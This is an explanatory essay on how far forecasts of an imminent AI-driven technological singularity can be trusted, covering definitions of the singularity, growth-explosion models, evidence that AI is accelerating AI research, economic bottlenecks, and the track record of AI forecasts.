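# Expecting a technological singularity soon: how far the forecast can be trusted, and what belief in it does to investment and behaviour

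## What it means to expect a singularity soon

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), starts to advance so fast that past experience no longer helps anyone predict what comes next. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and for decades it belonged mostly to mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists. It now has a much larger following. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that AI systems which do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among its co-authors, as are senior staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people in and around AI go further and expect a singularity within a few years, according to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally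 Correct* (Williams, 2026), a sympathetic sceptic's account of their views.

The claim that "the singularity is coming soon" is hard to agree or disagree with, because writers have given "singularity" at least four meanings, and "soon" can mean anything from a firm date to a spread of probabilities over several decades.

### What the word has meant

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because it goes to infinity. In a famous example from 1960, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that curve the population doubles each time the time left before that date halves. The date has now passed and the population is still finite, so the infinity marked the point where the formula failed.

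The word was already in use for technology by then. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technical progress as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann does not seem to have had thinking machines in mind, but the statistician I. J. Good did. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, teaching it how it itself works, and asking it to design something better. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, meaning far faster progress than ever before, and guessed 1978 as the date.

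Good's better-known statement came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first steps of the argument are hard to fault, but it does not specify how much better each generation would be than the last or how long each would take to build. Those two quantities determine whether there is an explosion or a long series of shrinking gains.

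*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity as the point past which "our models must be discarded" because the world no longer works as they describe. In this account by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the cause is greater-than-human intelligence, which could come from AI, computer networks that become intelligent, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He would have been surprised if the singularity arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Someone who expects a singularity in this sense can put a date on it but can say little about life afterwards, which makes it difficult to plan for.

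In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period when technical change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite and only look like a rupture to unenhanced humans. A smooth exponential curve has no special point, and the "knee" where it appears to take off depends on how one draws the axes. Kurzweil's date of 2045 therefore has to come from a chosen threshold, a billionfold increase in effective human intelligence.

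Economists ask what happens to output. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out, which doubles it about every 35 years. In the economic sense a singularity is a lasting break with that steadiness: growth that keeps speeding up. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two versions:

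- In a **Type I growth explosion** the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. This can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods. Leaving aside wear and tear, output then grows at the rate *g* + *sA*, where *A* is the level of technology, *g* is the rate at which it improves and *s* is the share of output that people save. As *A* rises, so does growth.
- In a **Type II growth explosion** output becomes infinite in a finite time. This can happen if machines also do all the work of finding new ideas.

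The Type II case follows from the equation *dA/dt* = *cA*^(1+ε) when ε is positive. Here *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant and ε measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. If ε is zero, every doubling of *A* takes equally long, and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, the doublings get slower. If ε is positive, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. (The population curve of 1960 is the case ε = 1.) In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a hypothetical case where ε = 0.39. The first doubling of software quality takes just under four months, the second about three and the third 2.3, and the infinite series ends in less than 17 months. Nobody expects *A* to become literally infinite, and Chan and colleagues, who use the same equation, treat the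 point where it does as the point where the model breaks down.

Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II event and Kurzweil a Type I event. Their reading of Kurzweil fits his own words, but their reading of Vinge is doubtful. Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that the mathematical analogy was to a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

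Milder outcomes are possible too. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys growth models in which AI permanently raises the growth rate once, as the Industrial Revolution did, and others in which it lowers growth. Economists therefore use a broader term, *transformative AI*, for AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival. The narrower term *singularity-style transition* refers to a change that is driven by AI improving itself or its successors and is fast enough to break with all earlier rates of progress.

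### Three events that often share one date

Williams splits the belief in an imminent singularity into three claims. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that such systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, with perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. Separating the claims is useful because each could be right about timing while the others are wrong.

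AI may automate AI research well before it surpasses all experts, because its abilities advance unevenly. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can finish in hours or days. They think AI could be superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman in general. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. This milestone comes before automated AI research and several steps before a singularity,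 so a headline that presents its date as the date of the singularity is misleading.

The wait between superhuman AI and a transformed economy could be longer. Aghion and colleagues model an economy of cognitive and physical tasks in which an AI improves itself without limit at the cognitive ones. If production cannot do without the physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output would grow explosively only if the AI also found ways to raise productivity in physical work very fast. Chan and colleagues note that this might be delayed because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators need to approve things. Jones calls such constraints "weak links" and points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. *Are We Approaching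 an Economic Singularity?*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), argues that the outcome depends on how easily information can substitute for labour, energy and materials. Growth may rise very fast if the substitution is easy, but otherwise better computers eventually stop mattering to the economy as a whole.

When the idea was new, an editor's note printed with Good's 1962 essay warned that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

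The gaps could still be short. Vinge contrasted a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people may argue about when it began, with a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours, and thought the hard version plausible. The events may also come out of order. Aghion and colleagues show that where capital can replace labour easily enough, growth can explode once machines perform a sufficient share of tasks, well short of all of them. But even enthusiasts often forecast gaps of years. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive by 2045.

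Two people can give different dates for the singularity even if they expect the same events at the same times. Suppose both expect automated AI research in 2028, AI better than any expert in 2031 and a transformed economy in 2040. One might say the singularity is two years away, meaning the first event, while the other says fourteen, meaning the last. A programmer at an AI company might reasonably plan around the early date, and someone with a pension around the late one.

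### A date and an arrival distribution

Even once the event is defined, a single year poorly describes what a careful person believes about when it will happen. An *arrival distribution* describes this more fully by giving a probability to each possible date, and to the event never happening. The *median* is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster who names one year is often giving the median, which means they see a 50% chance that the event will happen later or never.

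The simplest way to build an arrival distribution is from a *hazard rate*, the chance that the transition comes in a given year if it has not come before. If the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year, the chance that the transition has not come is 0.9 after one year, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after two, and 0.9 to the power *n* after *n* years. This chance falls to one half after about 6.6 years, which is the median arrival time, and is still 0.35 after ten years. Someone who holds this belief can therefore expect the transition in six or seven years and still see a 35% chance of waiting more than ten.

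Under this distribution, the transition is certain to happen eventually. Suppose the person adds a 20% chance that it is impossible and keeps the 10% hazard rate for the remaining 80%.

| Years from now | Chance it has arrived, 10% hazard rate | The same, with a 20% chance of never |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% |
| 20 | 88% | 70% |

Adding a 20% chance that the singularity never happens moves the median from 6.6 years away to 9.3. If ten years then pass without a singularity, the chance of never should rise from 20% to about 42%. Under the 10% annual hazard rate alone, the believer has no reason to revise the forecast as time passes, and the median stays 6.6 years away. That is consistent, but it makes the belief hard to test.

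Real hazard rates are unlikely to be constant. They may rise as AI takes on more of its own development, then fall later if the supply of computing power and researchers grows more slowly. The AI Futures Project gives this possible slowdown as a reason its uncertainty would spread over more years if arrival began to look later. The group also revises its medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A revision of that size is reasonable for someone who holds a wide distribution, but it would embarrass someone who had sold a house based on the earlier forecast.

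Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the uncertainty will clear up as the explosion approaches. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random moments, at a rate that rises with the AI's ability, so even an observer who knows every parameter can predict only a probability distribution for the explosion's date. The error, measured in months, shrinks as the date approaches, but not as a proportion of the time left. An observer who could be wrong by a year with two years to go could still be wrong by a month with two months to go.

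### Saving, investment and the real interest rate

A belief about the date affects the economy through people's decisions to save and invest. *Saving* is income that people do not spend on consumption now. *Investment*, to an economist, is spending on things that help to produce more later, such as factories, data centres and research. Buying existing shares does not count, though it may make it cheaper for a company to raise money to build. The *real interest rate* is the return on lending after subtracting inflation, so a loan at 5% earns about 2% in real terms when inflation is 3%. It links saving and investment because savers earn it and people who borrow to invest pay it. If many people come to think that they will soon be rich or dead, their reasons to save and invest change, and the real interest rate may change too.

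The belief therefore raises three questions. How confident can anyone reasonably be that a singularity-style transition will come within a given number of years? What do people who expect one do differently with their money, work and plans? If enough of them act on the belief, can they help make it true?

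## The argument for arrival within a few years

The case for a singularity-style transition within a few years rests on four premises:

1. AI can do most of the work of AI research.
2. AI research as a whole speeds up as a result.
3. This feedback is strong enough to overcome scarce computing power, slow experiments and ideas that get harder to find.
4. The resulting systems soon change the world outside the laboratory.

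Each premise matters only if the ones before it hold, so modest doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 41%. Researchers have measured a good deal about how well AI performs research tasks, but very little about how fast the benefits would reach a hospital or a steelworks.

### How much of the research AI can do

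The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in about six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a full year was four. AI's results are not mostly counterexamples, which a long search could find. Counterexamples make up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

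In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a faster method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Theorists had long assumed that any method must take exponential time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core algorithm with no human input. This is close to the daily work of AI researchers, who spend much of their time designing algorithms. The result makes it hard to maintain that AI cannot have new technical ideas.

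Solving these mathematics problems tests little of the judgment that AI research requires. A computer can check a proof, and mathematicians had already agreed that the problems were important. An AI researcher also has to choose which question to ask, decide whether a small gain in a noisy experiment is real, and drop an approach that isn't working. It may take months to learn whether such a decision was right. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to apply to these decisions than to code or proofs.

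METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, included tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes fast overall gains that are getting harder to measure.

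Models' judgment may be improving too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Anthropic comparison of people's and models' AI research decisions. Claude models from 2025 beat the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Models also generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though they are still weak at debugging.

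Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do, because real projects are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times those in either company's data.

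A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would mean a delay of about 20 months at the four-month doubling time of METR's original trend. Naam's more serious finding is that task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the delay will grow every month.

Whether AI already does "most of the work" depends on which work is counted. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Experts at a July 2025 workshop had already split along these lines. CSET's workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, says that one camp saw the start of full automation and another saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. AI is close to doing most of the work of writing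 code and running well-defined experiments, but not yet of deciding what to work on.

### Whether research as a whole goes faster

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from one company, Anthropic, where a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

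The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the result is sensitive to method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

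METR tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

Another possible explanation for the acceleration is reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed around then, when AI agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Each company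 sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which partly fits this explanation.

The shape of the curve is also debatable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a jump with no later acceleration could plausibly fit the public models, but doesn't fit once METR's data on unreleased models are added. The two readings are compatible, since dprkay's includes an acceleration as well as a jump. Anthropic's acceleration looks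 real, but the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much of it AI caused.

If AI did cause most of it, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

- Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
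- Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, so roughly four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure today to perhaps ten times.

If algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally to progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast and researchers to work nine times as fast. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to that. But the result depends heavily on the assumed doubling. If overall progress has really accelerated 1.4 times, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and researchers to work about 3.2 times as fast.

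Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. That holds only if each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

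Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can contribute a great deal in this sense without speeding up progress, if its help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An interview about a product line is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

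### When the feedback outruns its bottlenecks

A doubling of speed does not amount to an explosion. The question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. A standard equation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, makes its growth depend on the research effort *E*:

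*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, and a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β. When only humans do research, *E* does not depend on *A*, so if β is positive, growth slows unless the workforce keeps growing.

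Now suppose that AI does the research, and that effort rises in proportion to *A* because better algorithms get more work out of the same chips. Replacing *E* with *A* makes the growth rate *A*^(λ−β). This is the Type II explosion equation from the previous section, with ε = λ − β, so growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β.

Growth accelerates if λ > β, and the larger the difference, the faster it accelerates. Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes eight months. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, the second doubling takes seven months and the third six, and the infinite series of doublings takes just over five years in total. A difference of 0.39 shortens the total to under three years, and a difference of 0.05 lengthens it to almost 20.

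The two parameters are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When *A* grows at a steady rate, *E*^λ and *A*^β must grow equally fast, so λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at about 1, on the boundary.

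The assumption that effort rises in proportion to *A* is generous, so they use measurements instead. Better algorithms raise a model's capability, and more capable models add to research effort. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With λ/β at 1, acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

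Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and put the actual return at about 9%. By this estimate, the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding chips and staff.

But the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table changes only this estimate and keeps research effort tripling each year.

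| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a return of 9% would already be enough. Other corrections raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means that research effort has grown faster than the assumed tripling, λ/β is lower and the threshold is higher.

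Anthropic's staff now report a twelvefold speed-up, three times the April figure, but this does not obviously change the verdict. If the company's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, the slope that dprkay gives for METR's graph, then models gained 14 or 15 points in the half-year between the two reports, and the return per point is still only about 8%. This is only a rough check, because it treats two informal surveys as comparable.

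Scarce computing power makes the condition stricter. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and experiments, as Cotra assumes, and the computing power for experiments is fixed. Effort then rises only with the square root of *A*, so λ has to exceed twice β. With λ/β near 1, growth slows. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers soon add nothing, because there is no computing power for more experiments.

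A believer can answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. This helps if small experiments show what will work in large models, but some of the most valuable improvements may only show a benefit at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. Going beyond that limit would require more chips, even with perfect algorithms.

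Slow experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. If a project spends a fifth of its time waiting for training runs, making everything else instantaneous speeds it up fivefold at most. Similarly, AI may improve only some parts of the process. If a training method has two necessary steps that use equal resources, and AI reduces one step's use to zero, total efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A growth spurt could look just like the start of an explosion for a year or so.

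In practice computing power is growing too, with the world's stock of AI chips increasing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Progress can therefore keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not sustain it, but only as long as electricity, money and chip factories keep up. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of this point.

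Experts disagree widely about what comes next. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, take a more moderate view in a position paper summarised in *DeepMind argues against the singularity*. They expect a series of breakthroughs and consider one explosive leap unlikely, but they do not rule out runaway acceleration. This range of opinion seems about right, since even the sign of λ − β is uncertain.

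### From the laboratory to the rest of the world

Even if the feedback does run away, its effects might take a long time to appear in the economy. Nordhaus proposed tests for these effects that anyone can run on national statistics, based on his point about substitution. If information can easily replace labour and materials, then as computing gets cheaper, businesses should buy so much more of it that it takes up a growing share of their capital. Machines should also earn a growing share of national income, and productivity growth should speed up.

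Most of the tests failed in 2015. Productivity growth had been slowing. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were both rising, but Nordhaus thought they would need about a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity. The version he published in an economics journal in 2021 kept this conclusion.

More recent evidence from businesses is similar. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is less than half a percentage point a year, whereas a singularity in the economic sense would require growth far above its historical 2%. The economist John Quiggin titled an October 2026 essay *The Singularity has been postponed*.

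These are good reasons to think that an economic singularity has not begun, but they would give little warning if one were about to begin. National statistics describe the economy in the past, and executives have been asked about tools much weaker than the ones now in AI laboratories. An AI company can also greatly speed up its own research before the rest of the economy changes, because its revenue and investors pay for the chips. Nordhaus's tests might well stay negative until shortly before growth took off.

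A more basic obstacle is that the abilities that improve AI may differ from the ones that improve everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. The feedback needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could improve explosively at software, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while improving slowly at running a construction site, where good training data are scarce. The 2026 results in mathematics and the executives' answers are what one would expect early in such a split.

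The split might not last. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that a system that excels only at algorithms could invent an AI that learns new jobs from a handful of examples, as people do, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Nobody knows how hard such an AI is to invent, and the date of a transformed economy may depend more on that difficulty than on anything METR measured at Anthropic.

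Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on computing power, such cancellations hold back both research and its applications.

The philosopher Dan Williams accepts that the believers are right about the direction of progress but is more doubtful about the speed they predict. The evidence fits that position fairly well. AI now does a large part of AI research, and progress has accelerated at one leading company at least. A believer can reply that when progress compounds, even a large error about today's abilities moves the date by only a year or two. For example, a 33-fold gap in task length would delay it by 20 months. That reply works if the doublings keep coming at the same pace or faster. If λ exceeds β by only 0.05, the wait is still almost 20 years, not counting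 the time needed to rebuild factories.

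## How much confidence in a date is warranted

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many questions with known answers. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a check that used about a million such questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

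A singularity can arrive only once, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. The nearest substitute is the record of predictions about AI, which contains large errors in both directions.

### Dates that have passed

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. I. J. Good, who had once guessed 1978, thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear before the end of the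 century.

Simon and Newell had some evidence for their forecast. Their program had proved theorems from a famous treatise on logic, which seemed hard, and they expected easier-looking abilities to follow. Recognising a face or folding a shirt turned out to be much harder for machines than logic. Anyone who predicts a transformed economy because AI systems have produced mathematical proofs this year risks the same mistake, although current systems can do far more outside mathematics than Simon and Newell's program could do outside logic.

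Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known AI predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on the main problems of AI in one summer. The study found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment.

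*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of AI and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions did not differ noticeably from those of amateurs. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. A forecast of about twenty years is suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

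That habit may persist in surveys. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2061 in the version published in 2018 to 2047 in the one run in 2023. The new date was 24 years away at the time, and the review leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or fallen back into the old habit. The forecasts of two or three years that are now common at AI companies don't fit the pattern, so the old failures are less relevant to them.

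Two famous forecasts could still come true. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left, and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are still ahead. If the singularity arrives in 2029, Vinge will deserve credit for a forecast he made 36 years earlier. But a 25-year window is wide, and people have forgotten many other forecasters of the 1990s.

Some recent forecasts were also early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted one hit, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site picks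 the loudest claims, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right. Amodei's prediction also seems to have been a year or two early rather than wrong about what AI would do.

### Progress that came sooner than expected

Since 2022, forecasters who put numbers on AI's abilities have mostly underestimated them. A tournament that year collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

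Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

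Benchmark scores have also risen quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, the best score in the paper that introduced it in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Todd, who sits on the expert panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath as a whole by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was bolder than most of the panel's, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026.

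These errors are less independent than they look. Todd says the pace of AI progress rose in 2024, and that he and many other forecasters half expected it to fall back. Anyone who made that one mistake would have been wrong about a dozen benchmarks at once, so the dozen misses should not count as a dozen separate reasons to expect the next forecast to be too slow.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory did better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, a modest underestimate, since the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The biggest surprises were therefore in what AI can do in fields where computers can check the answers. A singularity-style transition also needs the slower changes outside the laboratory, which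 forecasters got roughly right.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also overestimated some technologies. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolating AI's progress where there is a trend to extend. But the singularity itself has no trend line, so a forecaster has to judge which score on which test would correspond to one.

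The tournament gives little guidance on whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100, and the best short-run forecasters were spread across the whole range of opinion.

Company heads have forecast more accurately than their reputation suggests. Todd finds that they were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. If longer forecasts also took one to three times as long as expected, "two to three years" would mean two to nine years. Nobody has tested this rule on forecasts that long.

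### What forecasters expect now

Most current forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Each forecaster defines AGI differently, and none of the definitions amounts to a singularity.

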